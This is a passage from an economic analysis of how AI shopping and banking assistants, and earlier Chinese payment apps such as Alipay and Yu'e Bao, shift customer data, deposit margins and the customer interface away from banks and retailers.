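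In the other, consumers own their records and can take them to the bank when they apply for a loan. In the model, this leaves consumers worse off. Suppose the bank offers a tiny reward to applicants who share their payment history. Risky borrowers gain nothing from a loan whatever the bank knows, so they take the reward. The bank can then infer that anyone who refuses is safe, and set terms that leave that person no gain. Safe borrowers do better to share too, because a payment history is an imperfect signal and leaves the bank unsure who is safe, so everyone ends up sharing for the tiny reward.

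The bank sees the same records either way. If safe and risky borrowers like the bank equally, they also get the same loans either way, and the only difference is what they pay for payment services. Those services cost less when the companies sell the data, so every consumer prefers that. A payment company bargains for all its users at once, whereas the bank can deal with applicants one at a time.

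This result depends on the payment companies passing on everything they earn from the sale. Parlour and colleagues note that less competitive companies would keep part of it. An assistant's provider could likewise sell its users' data for more than any of them could get alone, but how much of that money users would receive depends on how hard providers compete for them.

Akoguz and colleagues reach a related result with a different model, in which lenders use live payment data to monitor business borrowers. Sharing the data increases competition in lending, but it tends to make payment services more expensive, because a bank that can't keep the information to itself has less reason to offer cheap accounts to collect it.

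In *New Payment Rails*, Parlour and Rajan (2025) review the wider research and conclude that new payment methods can displace banks in lending as well as in payments, because whoever operates a payment system can learn from the payments that pass through it. Some of the new methods rely on banks, and others are designed to avoid them.

### Can wallet data replace a bank's own knowledge?

The best evidence that wallet companies lend on the strength of payment records comes from Alipay. *Cashless payment and financial inclusion* (Ouyang, 2026) uses the spread of shared bikes that came bundled with Alipay. The bikes reached different Chinese cities at different times and gave people a reason to start paying by app that had little to do with their finances. This avoids simply comparing heavy and light users of the app, who may differ in income or reliability. Ouyang found that adopting cashless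 payment raised access to credit by 56.3%, and that each 1% increase in payments through the app raised a user's credit line by 0.41%. The effects were stronger for older and less educated people, whom lenders have traditionally served less well.

A company can lend more without choosing its borrowers well, so repayment matters too. *The Rise of E-Wallet Super-Apps and Buy-Now-Pay-Later* (2023) combined transaction records from a leading Chinese wallet with randomised experiments. It found that the wallet's instalment credit reached underserved consumers without increasing their debts or late payments. The paper attributes this partly to the app's disciplining effect on borrowers. Someone who relies on a wallet every day has a good reason not to default on its loans, so better information may not be the whole explanation.

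In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2017) compared outside data directly with conventional credit records, although their data came from phones rather than wallets. They used the call records of a South American telecom company's customers to predict whether those customers would repay credit. The fifth of customers whom the method rated riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth it rated safest. For people with short credit histories, it predicted default better than models that used credit bureau data. It worked about as well for people with no credit history, whom the bureau models can't score.

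Wallet data can also help banks. *QR Code-Based Mobile Payments and Financial Inclusion* (Beck, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2022) studied about half a million Chinese firms. Firms that took payments by QR code gained access to credit from the technology company that ran the payment system. These firms also found it easier to borrow from banks, partly because their first loans from the technology company were recorded in the credit registry.

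In Kenya, a bank and the operator of the mobile money service M-Pesa launched a loan product, M-Shwari, in 2012. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) summarises a study that found 34% of eligible people took such loans, mostly in addition to other credit. After a fall in income, borrowers were about 6 percentage points less likely to go without essentials.

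Most of this evidence concerns people and small firms about whom banks knew little. It shows that payment data can supply some of the missing information, but not that a wallet could judge borrowers better than a bank that has handled their salaries and bills for ten years. A wallet may not need to, if banks are willing to lend to the customers it selects. Others supplied most of the money for the credit that Alipay's parent company arranged. As of mid-2020, partner institutions had underwritten or investors had bought about 98% of the outstanding balance, according to a prospectus that Parlour and colleagues cite.

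### What each side sees when an assistant acts

A digital wallet provider learns what people bought, but an assistant provider can also learn what they wanted and what they decided against. Suppose the saver from the first section turned down an account paying 4.2% because it would have locked up her money for a year. Her assistant's provider would know the reason, but the bank would not know that the lock-up was why she declined.

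How much the institution can still see depends on how the assistant reaches it:

| Route | What the provider can see | What the institution still sees | What the institution misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant advises and the user acts | Her request, rivals' offers, the options she rejected | An ordinary visit and the transaction | Why she came, and which rivals she considered |
| The assistant logs in as her | The same, plus every page it opens | Log-ins, page views and the transaction | Whether a click reflects her interest or the software's search method |
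| The assistant uses an API | The same as for advice, plus any balances and past transactions she shares | Its full records, and the requests for data | What she asked that led to those requests |
| The assistant pays a shop by card | The same as for advice, plus the order she approves | The order and delivery details | The browsing before the order, and sometimes a lasting card number |

The API route differs most from the Chinese case, in which banks lost the records themselves. When the saver lets an assistant read her account, the provider gets a copy of her transactions and the bank keeps the original. The bank still knows as much about her spending as it did before, but it loses exclusive access to the data, which in the models above reduces what it can earn from lending.

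An assistant's provider can't see a user's cash or the accounts she hasn't connected, and neither side knows what she would have chosen if she had compared the banks herself. The provider also lacks a lender's records of who defaulted and how much the lender recovered. It could spot some missed repayments in a connected account, but to turn conversations into credit scores it would need many cases in which it knew how the loan ended. Björkegren and Grissen had such data because the telecom company had extended the credit. An assistant's provider would probably need to work with a lender or become one.

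Purchases through Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, show how this information can be split among several companies. Muse pays through Link, a wallet run by the payments company Stripe. According to Stripe, Muse can use the customer's saved payment method at more than a million businesses that accept Link. Elsewhere, Link issues a virtual card that works only for the purchase the customer has approved, so the shop gets a card number that won't be used again. Muse never receives the customer's underlying payment details.

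This is good for security, but a shop that recognises returning customers by their card numbers would have to rely on a delivery address, an email address or a loyalty account instead. The customer's own bank loses no information if the charge reaches it under the shop's name, but if it sees only a payment to Link, it is in the same position as the Chinese banks.

Muse, meanwhile, collects information about customers that shops usually have to guess. A supermarket, for example, might need months of receipts to work out that a household avoids gluten. The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe powered checkout* reports that Muse remembers what users tell it. It can turn a saved recipe into a shopping list, or allow for guests' dietary restrictions when it plans a party.

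A provider may not be free to use everything its assistant learns. PPC Land, a trade site about online advertising, reports that Meta says it keeps Muse conversations out of its advertising systems and lets users opt out of having them used for training. Meta also plans a version that encrypts a user's data with a key that only the user holds. Under that design, the shop could lose the information without Meta being able to read it. For now, the separation from advertising depends on Meta keeping its promise, and Meta earned $59 billion from advertising in a single quarter of 2026.

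### Sales that retailers can't trace

Retailers spend money on advertising according to what they think brings in customers. Conventional tracking follows someone from an advertisement to a click to a sale. An assistant can do the research and comparison in one conversation that the retailer can't see.

Suppose a man asks an assistant for a good rucksack, and it recommends a brand he has never heard of. The next day he searches for the brand by name and buys the rucksack from its website, and the retailer's software credits the search engine with the sale. Rijo (2026), in *AI-shaped sales often get credited to search and direct, IAB warns*, reports on data cited by the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the online advertising industry's trade body, showing that only 8.8% of the visits that followed an AI system's mention of a brand came directly from the AI system. In an IAB study, 44%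 of advertising buyers said they used brand-name searches and direct visits as a stand-in for AI influence they couldn't track.

In November 2026 the IAB published a framework for classifying sales by whether a person or an AI system started the search, chose the product and completed the purchase. It also specifies the evidence a company needs to claim credit for a sale. AI platforms hold much of that evidence and don't disclose it, so a retailer that wants to know how an assistant affected its sales may have to ask the assistant's provider, which has an interest in the answer.

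An assistant that shops by itself is even harder to track. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code, found that Muse can operate a shop's website in its own browser and type card details into the checkout form. PPC Land reports that shops have no widely used way to tell such an assistant from a program copying their catalogue. A page view, which used to suggest that a person was interested in a product, may now mean only that software was checking a price.

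Shoppers can also move their research to an assistant but keep buying from the same retailer. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that more than half of consumers who use AI for research they once did on Amazon still buy there. Amazon no longer sees all the searches and comparisons that led to those orders. Smaller shops may gain customers this way, since 45% of people who shop with AI have bought from a retailer they had never tried.

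### Is the transaction enough?

An institution could argue that it still sees the most important information. A shop knows what it sold, to which address and at what price, and a bank knows who its depositors are. TechRepublic's *AI Shopping Traffic Raises Retail Customer Data Concerns* (2026) also describes how retailers are trying to keep customer information by having assistants send shoppers to the retailers' own websites to pay.

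A recent IAB survey gives this reply some support. *AI agents obscure advertisers' view into customer journey data* (Adams, 2026) reports that data on completed sales has held up fairly well, but the steps between a shopper's first contact and the purchase have become harder to track. Losses were most common in search data, with 39% of respondents saying they had lost some because of AI. However, *39% Of Advertisers Are Losing Search Query Data* (Jarboe, 2026) notes that 45% of the 350 advertisers surveyed said they were getting more search data. The survey didn't measure how much data each advertiser had gained or lost, so it can't show whether the industry as a whole now has less information, but it does rule out the idea that assistants have left retailers with no information about their customers.

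For lending, the reply is mostly right. The studies that predicted default from account records used money coming in, borrowing and spending. A bank keeps all of this data if its customer's assistant uses an API or a card token that passes on the shop's name. It would lose the data if payments moved to a wallet run by the provider that hid the merchants, or if the customer moved their main account elsewhere. Assistants make it easier to move accounts, even if they hide no data.

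Transaction records are less useful when an institution needs to know why people didn't buy. A bank's records can show that deposits fell in March, but not that savers were leaving because a rival allowed instant withdrawals. A shop can't tell from its orders that people liked a coat but found the sleeves too short. Companies used to learn some of these reasons from searches on their own websites, abandoned baskets and phone calls to staff. They can still run surveys and price experiments, but these are slower and cover fewer people. An AI assistant's provider can compare the reasons that millions of users gave for choosing one company over another.

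Public offices have a similar problem. A benefits agency that tracks where applicants abandon its online form can find a confusing question and rewrite it. If assistants fill in the form, the agency receives more complete applications but may never learn that the question is confusing, while the assistants' providers have a record of everyone who asked what it meant.

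## Income that depends on customers staying put

An AI assistant can reduce what a bank earns from a customer even if the bank keeps all its records of her. Part of what banks earn from ordinary savers is inertia income, the money an institution makes because customers do not compare or switch. Assistants make comparing and switching easier. Savers have had an easy way to leave low-interest bank accounts at least twice before, in the United States in the late 1970s and in China after 2013, and both times they moved a great deal of money.

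### A checking account that pays nothing

Suppose a man keeps $10,000 in a checking account that pays no interest. Another bank offers the same services and pays 3%, or $300 a year, but his bank has a branch on his street, which is worth $100 a year to him. If he compared the two accounts, his bank would have to pay him at least $200 a year to keep him. Because he doesn't compare them, it pays him nothing, and the $200 is inertia income. The other $100 is an ordinary price for the branch. An outsider can see the $300 gap but not what the branch is worth to him, so estimates of inertia income based on the gap alone tend to be too high.

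McKinsey reports that in June 2025 American banks paid an average of 0.07% on interest-bearing checking accounts and 0.38% on savings accounts, while the best online savings accounts paid over 4%. Net interest income, the difference between the interest banks earn and the interest they pay, provides about 30% of retail banks' profit worldwide.

Curinos traces customer inertia to three kinds of friction. A customer has to notice that better accounts exist, make the effort to switch, and gain enough to justify that effort. An assistant can find better accounts and do most of the work of switching. It can't increase the gain, but a small gain may be enough if switching takes little effort.

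Some of this income helps pay for free accounts, including those of people who keep only a few hundred dollars in them. If assistants moved all the large idle balances elsewhere, banks would probably start charging fees they now waive, and people with little money to move would pay them too.

### Money market funds and Regulation Q

Regulation Q, which came out of the Banking Acts of 1933 and 1935, helped American banks by banning interest on checking accounts and letting the Federal Reserve cap the rates they paid on savings. The caps began to hurt savers badly when market interest rates rose sharply in the 1970s. Ordinary savers were stuck with the capped rates, but wealthy people could buy short-term debt themselves, and from June 1970 the caps didn't apply to deposits of $100,000 or more, as Buchak, Hu and Wei point out in *FinTech as a Financial Liberator*.

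Money market funds gave small savers a way round it by passing on market rates, minus a fee. American funds grew from about $4 billion at the end of 1977 to about $220 billion at the end of 1982. They also began to offer cheque-writing, so a saver could use a fund for much of what she did with a bank account.

Banks responded with their own workarounds, such as accounts that swept idle balances into investments. Congress voted in 1980 to phase out the ceilings, and in 1982 it let banks offer insured money market accounts with no cap on the rate. Money market funds shrank by about $40 billion the following year. The ceilings on savings rates were gone by 1986.

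Savers in 1979 had a stronger reason to leave the banking system than savers do now, because the law capped the interest rate at the same level for every bank and comparing banks would have gained them little. Any American bank can now pay 4%, and some do. Customers who still earn nothing have already passed up better offers, so they may be slower to move than customers were in the 1970s.

### Yu'e Bao

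China also capped deposit rates until October 2015. In June 2013 Alipay launched Yu'e Bao, a money market fund inside its payment app. Such funds had existed in China for ten years, but banks were their main distributors and had little reason to promote them, since they drew away cheap deposits. At the end of 2012, households' holdings in money market funds were less than 1% of their bank deposits.

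Alipay's users could start with a yuan or less, withdraw their money within seconds and spend it directly in shops. Interest on ordinary demand deposits was capped at about 0.35%, and for its first two years Yu'e Bao paid roughly five percentage points more. The difference was worth about 136 yuan a year, or a little over $20, on the average balance of 2,717 yuan. Forty million people joined within six months. At its peak the fund held nearly 1.7 trillion yuan (about $260 billion), equal to about a tenth of what Chinese households had kept in demand deposits before it started.

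Showing that Yu'e Bao caused banks to lose deposits is harder, because savers might have been leaving weak local banks anyway. Buchak and colleagues obtained monthly counts of Alipay and Yu'e Bao users in each city, and records of purchases of the fund, from Ant Group, Alipay's parent company. They matched these to 145 banks with 138,231 branches. They classified a bank as heavily exposed if most of its branches were in cities with many Yu'e Bao users.

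To isolate the fund's effect, they used two facts about each city that predated it: how many residents already used Alipay, and how far the city was from Alipay's headquarters in Hangzhou. Both predict how quickly people took up Yu'e Bao. The method assumes that neither affected bank deposits in any other way, and the data mostly fit that assumption. The more exposed banks had not been growing more slowly in 2010–2012, before Yu'e Bao existed. After the launch, their household demand deposits grew more slowly than those of other banks. Household time deposits and company deposits, for which the fund was a poor substitute, showed no such effect.

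The size of the effect is less clear. Exposure enters the calculation as a logarithm, so if the deposit figures use the same units as the paper's lending figures, household deposits grew about 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points more slowly at a bank with 10% more exposure. That is much more plausible than the paper's statement that a 1% increase in exposure cut the growth of household deposits by 7–9%, which would mean that a modest difference in exposure wiped out growth altogether. The method compares banks with each other, so it can't show how much the whole banking system lost.

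Banks first tried to stop the outflow. Some limited how much customers could transfer to Yu'e Bao each day, and in March 2014 senior officers of state-owned banks asked the central government to restrict it. When that failed, banks began offering similar funds. More than 20 did so in 2014, and 40 did by the end of 2016. The most exposed banks were more likely to offer one. Savers could then get a market rate from their own bank even if they had never used Alipay.

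Savers clearly gained from this, including people whom banks had served badly. Before Yu'e Bao, banks offered market returns through products that typically required an investment of about 50,000 yuan, while the median household had financial assets of 6,000 yuan. Living in a city where Yu'e Bao had spread early increased the use of such funds more among households that had low incomes or knew little about finance than among others.

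Yu'e Bao put most of the money back into the banking system as deposits that paid negotiated market rates, so banks still had the funding but lost much of their margin on it. Even so, Buchak and colleagues found no sign that the more exposed banks became less profitable than the others.

Some of the loss may have fallen on borrowers. In the same study, a typical difference in exposure was associated with 6.5 percentage points lower growth in company lending, and small firms were hit hardest. *FinTech, Banking and Monetary Policy Transmission* (Zhu and Lu, 2021) also used Ant's data, but found that exposed banks didn't cut their lending between 2012 and 2014. Instead, the banks ran down liquid assets and issued bonds to make up for the lost deposits. After the rate ceiling ended in 2015, these banks raised their deposit rates by more than others, attracted more deposits and lent more, at lower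 interest rates. The disagreement over the early years matters because savers benefit less overall if their employers can't get loans.

Ant provided the data for both studies, and *FinTech as a Financial Liberator* has an author who advises a think tank associated with Alibaba. But the central finding doesn't depend much on trusting either company, because anyone could compare what Yu'e Bao and the banks were paying.

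Alipay came between savers and their banks with its money market fund, Yu'e Bao, and most of the margin the banks lost appears to have gone to savers. This is evidence that interface capture is not simply a loss, but other intermediaries may not share the gains. Yu'e Bao had to attract people who could leave their money where it was and could easily judge the fund by its yield.

### When an app's ranking changed the funds

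Share funds are harder to judge because nobody knows in advance which will do best, so buyers depend more on what they are shown. In 2012 China began letting technology companies sell other firms' mutual funds, and by 2014 the largest apps offered nearly all of them.

Hong, Lu and Pan (2023), in *FinTech Platforms and Mutual Fund Distribution*, studied how this affected investors and fund managers. The apps usually ranked funds by their returns over the past 12 months, without adjusting for risk, and a phone screen had room for about 8 to 12 funds. The top tenth of share funds by past returns attracted net new money equal to 3.03% of their assets in an average quarter between 2008 and 2012, and 20.84% between 2013 and 2017. In the United States, the figure stayed at around 6% throughout.

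Other changes in the Chinese market could have caused this, but the timing points to the apps. Funds joined them on different dates, and the link between a fund's past returns and its new money became more than three times as strong once it had joined. Three further results suggest that the list itself was responsible:

- The effect was strongest for the top 12 funds and fell steeply for funds that users had to scroll down to find.
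- Returns over 12 months, the usual default, predicted where the money went much better than returns over other periods or returns adjusted for risk.
- A fund's rank among its own company's funds, which the apps didn't display, showed no such change.

The apps had also made funds cheaper to buy, but the effect was about as large for funds that were already cheap to buy.

Fund managers now had a reason to take more risk. If the market rises by 20%, a cautious fund might gain 18% and a bold one that owns similar shares 22%. When hundreds of funds have similar returns, those four points may be enough to put the bold fund on the first screen and bring in a lot of new money. If the market falls by 20%, the bold fund loses 22% and the cautious one 18%, but neither would have reached the first screen anyway, so the bold manager loses little by gambling while the investors bear the larger loss.

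Hong and colleagues tested this by ranking funds on nine months of returns and measuring their risk over the next three months, when a manager close to the top could still affect the 12-month ranking. Once funds were on the apps, those in the top tenth became more volatile relative to the rest. For mixed funds, which hold both shares and bonds, the difference was about 0.11 percentage points a day, against typical daily volatility of about 1 percentage point. Nearly all of it came from greater exposure to the market as a whole. Managers had little room to pick shares better, but they could always bet more on the market, and a list based on raw returns rewarded that.

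Hong and colleagues don't consider the extra risk large, and their evidence on later performance is inconclusive. But the funds that attracted this money did not later earn noticeably more than others. The apps had given investors lower fees and a wider choice, which many used to buy whatever had just gone up.

Managers responded to the apps' sorting rule because it determined who got the money, even though the apps didn't ask them to change their portfolios. Banks would have similar reasons to respond to assistants. If assistants ranked savings accounts by headline rate, banks would benefit from offering a high rate for three months and a poor one afterwards. Ranking accounts by the interest a customer would earn over two years would remove that incentive. An assistant can also tailor its answer to each user, so it need not send everyone to the same dozen products, but it may recommend only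 one or two, fewer than a phone screen would show.

Fund buyers weren't getting neutral advice before either. Hong, Lu and Pan (2022) noted in an earlier draft of the paper that banks' own apps usually put funds from affiliated companies at the top. The intermediary's share could also be small. Ant's net income from selling funds in 2017 was 10.5 billion yuan, about half a percent of the 2.23 trillion yuan in sales.

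### What three large banks could lose

In early October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo held about $1.6 trillion in deposits that paid no interest, a figure PYMNTS cites in *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). According to 张雅琦 (Zhang Yaqi)'s *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the deposits make up 16% of the three banks' liabilities. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, nearly half of the banks' combined profit after tax.

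The multiplication is right apart from rounding (3% of $1.6 trillion is $48 billion), but the comparison with profit overstates the loss. Banks can deduct interest from their taxable income, so at the American federal rate of 21%, an extra $47 billion in interest would reduce after-tax profit by about $37 billion. That would still be an enormous loss, but closer to a third of profit than a half.

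The calculation also assumes that the banks would have to pay 3% on every dollar. In practice it would depend on how many customers were ready to move and how the banks responded. Suppose that a bank could keep a customer by paying 3%, and that replacing a lost deposit with other borrowing would cost it 4%. The three banks together would then face these annual costs before tax:

| Share of the money whose owners are ready to move | Pay 3% only to those owners | Let them leave and borrow at 4% | Pay everyone 3% |
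|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.8 billion | $6.4 billion | $48 billion |
| 25% | $12 billion | $16 billion | $48 billion |
| 50% | $24 billion | $32 billion | $48 billion |
| 75% | $36 billion | $48 billion | $48 billion |

On these assumptions, a bank shouldn't raise everyone's rate until customers holding three quarters of the money are about to leave. Before then, it does better to lose the customers who move and keep paying the others nothing. Its cheapest option is to offer 3% only to people who would otherwise leave. Some banks already price deposits selectively. According to Banking Dive, U.S. Bank's chief financial officer, John Stern, described a "surgical" approach that sets rates for individuals or metropolitan areas.

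Assistants could make selective pricing much harder. It works because most customers never find out about the better rate or ask for it. An assistant could ask on behalf of every user, including those who would never have left. The cost would then move towards the last column even if hardly anyone changed banks.

The share of customers who move their money can also differ from the share of money that moves. If a tenth of customers hold half the idle money, a bank has to worry about those customers, and they have the most to gain from an assistant. But some of the $1.6 trillion will probably stay where it is, because people need cash in a checking account to pay their bills and businesses keep working balances. Bankers at a June 2026 investor conference said that company treasurers already manage their cash closely, so assistants would change little for them.

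### What the forecasts assume

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, describes a scenario in which assistants move household cash from accounts that pay 0.1% into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. If every household did this, Slok warns, banks could lose much of the low-cost deposits they use to fund loans, which would threaten the financial system. In *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, Vigna (2026) considers this warning only slightly premature.

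McKinsey's more limited forecast for Europe is that banks' net interest margins could shrink by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points if 10–20% of consumers let assistants move their spare cash. Simple arithmetic gives much the same range. If a tenth of deposits start earning three points more, the average cost of deposits rises by 0.3 points, and if a fifth start earning two and a half points more, it rises by 0.5. So the forecast is roughly what would happen if adopters moved nearly all their money, but it doesn't show how many people will adopt.

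The average American bank had a margin of 3.39% at the end of 2025, according to *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium*. A fall of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points would cut that margin by about 9–15%.

Consultancies also tend to describe what happens if banks don't react. McKinsey's *Banking's AI angst* warns that profits will fall if banks do nothing, and recommends that they build their own assistants. Abbott gives a similar warning for Accenture, another consultancy, in *The AI prompt that could wipe out banks' net interest income*. Both firms may well be right about the danger, but they would also benefit if banks believed them, because they sell banks advice about technology.

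### Why people may stay anyway

Bank executives at the June conference were mostly unworried, though they too had an interest, since they were speaking to investors. Bill Demchak, chief executive of PNC, said that people with about $10,000 in a checking account weren't trying to earn another 0.2 percentage points on a spare $1,000. That would be $2 a year, and he is surely right that few people would bother. But the actual gap is much bigger, since the same $1,000 would earn $33 a year at 3.3%.

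Customers at some other banks have even less to move. The average day-to-day checking balance at Citizens is about $3,500, and the median consumer deposit balance at Truist is about $1,500. Even if a Truist customer with the median balance could move all of it, 3% would bring her only $45 a year. She might reasonably decide that $45 wasn't worth giving an assistant access to her account.

The Chinese experience suggests that people will sometimes move their money for a small gain. Yu'e Bao's average balance was about $440, and its users gained a little over $20 a year. Incomes were lower in China, so $20 meant more, but ease probably mattered too. Alipay's users already trusted the app, used it often and could move money with a few taps. An assistant that only recommended an account and left the user to fill in the forms would remove much less of the effort.

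The best evidence for the bankers is that Americans have had better offers for years and mostly left their deposits where they were. Brendan Coughlin, president of Citizens, pointed out that direct banks, which have no branches, have consistently paid as much as regional banks or more, yet their share of American deposits has stayed at about 12–13%. On the other side, McKinsey notes that many savers moved their money without any help from AI when interest rates rose in 2022. People seem to respond when the gap is large and widely discussed, and to forget about it otherwise. An assistant that checks rates every week would also detect the gap when it is small or out of the news.

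Trust may be a bigger obstacle than indifference. *Bank Customers Don't Trust AI With Their Money* (Prior, 2026) reports that 49% of bank customers trust the accuracy of financial information from AI, compared with 79% for information directly from their bank. Letting software move money takes more trust than reading its advice. PYMNTS found that 37% of "AI power users" rely on AI as their main tool for managing money, but power users are by definition the people most comfortable with AI.

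Experts interviewed for Crosman's *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026) expected technical hurdles and inertia to prevent a mass movement of deposits any time soon. Frequent transfers between accounts can look like money laundering and trigger a bank's alarms. Many American payments still go through older, slower systems, so money that leaves a checking account on Monday may not be back in time for a bill on Tuesday. Several of the largest banks have also restricted outside agents' access to accounts.

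Bankers as a group are less confident than the conference suggested. Seay (2026) describes a survey of 402 American bank executives by IntraFi, which provides deposit services to banks. Respondents saw the growing use of AI for financial advice as a threat to their relationships with depositors, although their most specific worries were about stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency.

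If people start using assistants to manage their cash, inertia will work differently. A saver who does nothing now leaves her money at 0%, but once she has given an assistant a standing instruction, it will keep moving her money to wherever it judges best without further action from her. She may stop checking its choices, as she once stopped checking her bank's rates. The assistant's provider could then earn income from her inertia, as her bank did.

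### Card rewards and sponsored listings

Credit card companies also earn money from inattentive customers. McKinsey puts card revenue at $234 billion in 2024, including interest, merchant fees and rewards that customers never claim. More than a fifth of cardholders in one survey had redeemed no rewards in the past year. Only part of the $234 billion is inertia income, since many people borrow on a card because they need the money. But an assistant could use the best card for each purchase, claim points before they expire and move a debt before a low introductory rate runs out.

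*Agentic Commerce Means New Business Models* (Birch, 2026) gives the example of a $1,000 premium card that provides only $300 of benefits a year. A person might keep the card because it is metal and looks impressive, but an assistant would not count that as a benefit. Birch also reports that a couple of large American card issuers have blocked an app that tells customers which card to use for each purchase.

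Better use of rewards doesn't always save money overall. If an assistant moves a customer to a card with more generous points, the shop may pay a higher fee and, as with hotel booking fees, may pass it on to all its customers. An assistant could avoid the card fee by paying directly from a bank account. This would save much more in North America, where the fees typically run from 1.3% to 3.25%, than in the European Union, which caps them at 0.2% for debit cards and 0.3% for credit cards.

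Estimates of what banks would lose this way depend on how people would otherwise have paid. Kapronasia estimated that Chinese banks lost about $20 billion in fees in 2015, but a bank lost no card fee when a customer switched from cash to Alipay, because cash payments had never earned it one. ChatGPT Wallet charges the customer's existing card, so the issuer still collects its fee.

Amazon's exposure comes from advertising. Sellers pay it to place their products high in its search results, a business that Birch puts at more than $50 billion. This income depends on people starting their search at Amazon and choosing from what they see first. Birch describes buying a network switch there without looking elsewhere, because Amazon already had the delivery details and could bring it the next morning. An assistant would have compared other shops and could have ignored the sponsored results. Amazon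 has responded by blocking some shopping assistants.

Income from sponsored results could pass to a new intermediary more easily than a bank's margin on idle deposits. A saver who moves her money from an account paying 0% to one paying 4% gets most of the difference herself. But if a shopper stops looking at Amazon's sponsored results, sellers still want her attention and could offer the same money to her assistant's provider.

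Insurance is more like the savings account, but the sums are much larger. 中财网's *AI智能代理强势来袭 银行零售利润模式面临巨变* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, mentions a New York technology entrepreneur who used Meta's Muse to change car insurer in five minutes and saved $3,500 a year. One technology entrepreneur's experience can't show what most drivers would save. But far more people would be willing to try an assistant to save even a tenth of that $3,500 than to earn $45 of interest.

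JPMorgan has been testing Smart Cash, an AI tool that moves a customer's money between checking and higher-paying products at the bank's own brokerage, rather than relying on customers to leave their money where it is. Like the Chinese banks that copied Yu'e Bao, JPMorgan would give up some of its margin to keep the customer, who would earn more interest and still use its app.

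## Why some banks lost the interface to payment apps and others kept it

In Shanghai, Mumbai and São Paulo, people pay for lunch by scanning a code with their phones. In Shanghai they mostly use Alipay or WeChat Pay, in Mumbai PhonePe or Google Pay, and in São Paulo their own bank's app. The codes and phones are much the same, but the cities differed in who owned the payment rail, which companies could send instructions over it, and how well people could pay before the apps arrived.

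### China: private connections to one bank after another

Alipay grew out of a payment problem at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. *Money, technology and banking* (Chui, 2021) reports that in 2003, buyers didn't want to pay before the goods arrived, and sellers didn't want to ship them before being paid. Cards couldn't solve this, because 85% of Chinese people had no credit or debit card, according to a survey published in 2005. Taobao therefore began holding each buyer's money until the buyer confirmed delivery. Banks processed the resulting transfers by hand, and as the volume grew they threatened to stop. In December 2004 Alibaba set up Alipay to handle the transfers itself.

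Tencent, which owns WeChat, got into payments through its older messaging service, QQ, where users bought outfits for their online characters with a virtual currency. In 2005 it launched Tenpay, the payment service that now runs WeChat Pay. Chui concludes that both companies were "accidental financiers" at first, and built payment systems because their main businesses needed them.

Banks didn't serve small shops well either. In 2011 a shop that wanted to take cards had to pay a deposit of 2,000 to 3,000 yuan for a terminal, give up 1–3% of each sale and wait at least a day for its money. A shop could accept Alipay with a printed QR code.

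China had no shared system for online payments that companies like Alipay could use, so they built their own. CGAP's *Public Clearinghouse Could Shake Up China’s Mobile Payment Market* describes how Alipay and WeChat Pay signed separate contracts with dozens of banks. If a payment company has an account at every bank, it can settle a purchase without moving money between banks. When a customer spends 30 yuan, her bank moves the money from her account to the company's account at the same bank. The company then pays the shop from its account at the shop's bank. Each bank sees a payment to or from Alipay, and only Alipay sees both the customer's side and the shop's side. In effect, the two companies were running clearing houses without a licence.

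This network was also hard to copy. A new payment company would have had to negotiate with the same banks one at a time, with far fewer users to offer them.

### What the Chinese state took back

In 2016 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, approved a public clearing house called NetsUnion (Wanglian). From mid-2018 payment companies had to send their transactions with banks through it. The central bank and its subsidiaries took 37% of the shares, while Alipay and Tencent received 9.61% each. CGAP reports that critics thought the government wanted to protect banks that were losing customers and data. The government said it needed better oversight of a large part of the financial system, and regulators could indeed see little of how the money moved.

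NetsUnion also gave small payment companies a ready-made connection to the banks. It now links more than 3,000 banks with more than 100 payment companies, according to 金融界's *网联参展2026中国国际金融展，创新打造数智支付“实景体验区* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. *网联平台单日处理支付交易46.4亿笔 创历史新高* (吴, 2026) reports that NetsUnion processed a record 4.64 billion payments on 20 October 2026, during the sales before the Singles' Day shopping festival.

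The central bank also took control of the money that users kept in their wallets. At the end of 2016 payment companies held 460 billion yuan ($73 billion) for customers, about as much as the deposits of China's sixteenth-largest bank. The companies kept this money at commercial banks in their own names, which earned them interest and made them valuable customers of the banks they were negotiating with. Since January 2019 they have had to deposit all of it with the central bank. The total had reached 2.51 trillion yuan (about $350 billion) by November 2025, according to the People's Bank of China's *Balance Sheet of Monetary Authority* (2025). That is less than 2% of what Chinese households keep in banks, so most people's savings stayed in the banking system even though they used a wallet to reach their bank.

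Regulators turned next to lending. Ant Group, Alipay's parent, applied in August 2020 to sell about $30 billion of shares at a valuation of more than $200 billion. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale in November, two days before trading was due to begin. Banks and investors held nearly all of the 2.15 trillion yuan of loans arranged through Ant's apps, and new rules required online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. In 2021 the central bank told Ant to end improper links between Alipay and its credit products, and to give customers more choice over how they paid.

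Ant moved its consumer lending into a licensed company with its own capital. Its founder, Jack Ma, gave up control in January 2023, and regulators fined the group about 7.1 billion yuan that July. The lending company had 313.6 billion yuan of loans on its books at the end of 2025, according to 中财网's *蚂蚁支付41%市占消金第一 金融科技龙头优势凸显* (2026), an article on an investors' site. That is roughly seven times what Ant had on its books in mid-2020. Ant now stands to lose much more of its own money if borrowers don't repay.

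### What the apps kept

Payment apps in China kept their users. In the third quarter of 2026, non-bank payment companies handled 323.4 billion payments, while customers made 62.4 billion mobile payments through banks, according to central bank figures in 金融界's *零售支付收缩、跨境结算走强，支付体系风向变了？* (2026). The bank payments averaged about 2,216 yuan, against 243 yuan for the non-bank companies, and totaled 138 trillion yuan against 78 trillion. People apparently use payment apps for small purchases such as lunch, and their bank's app for rent or large transfers.

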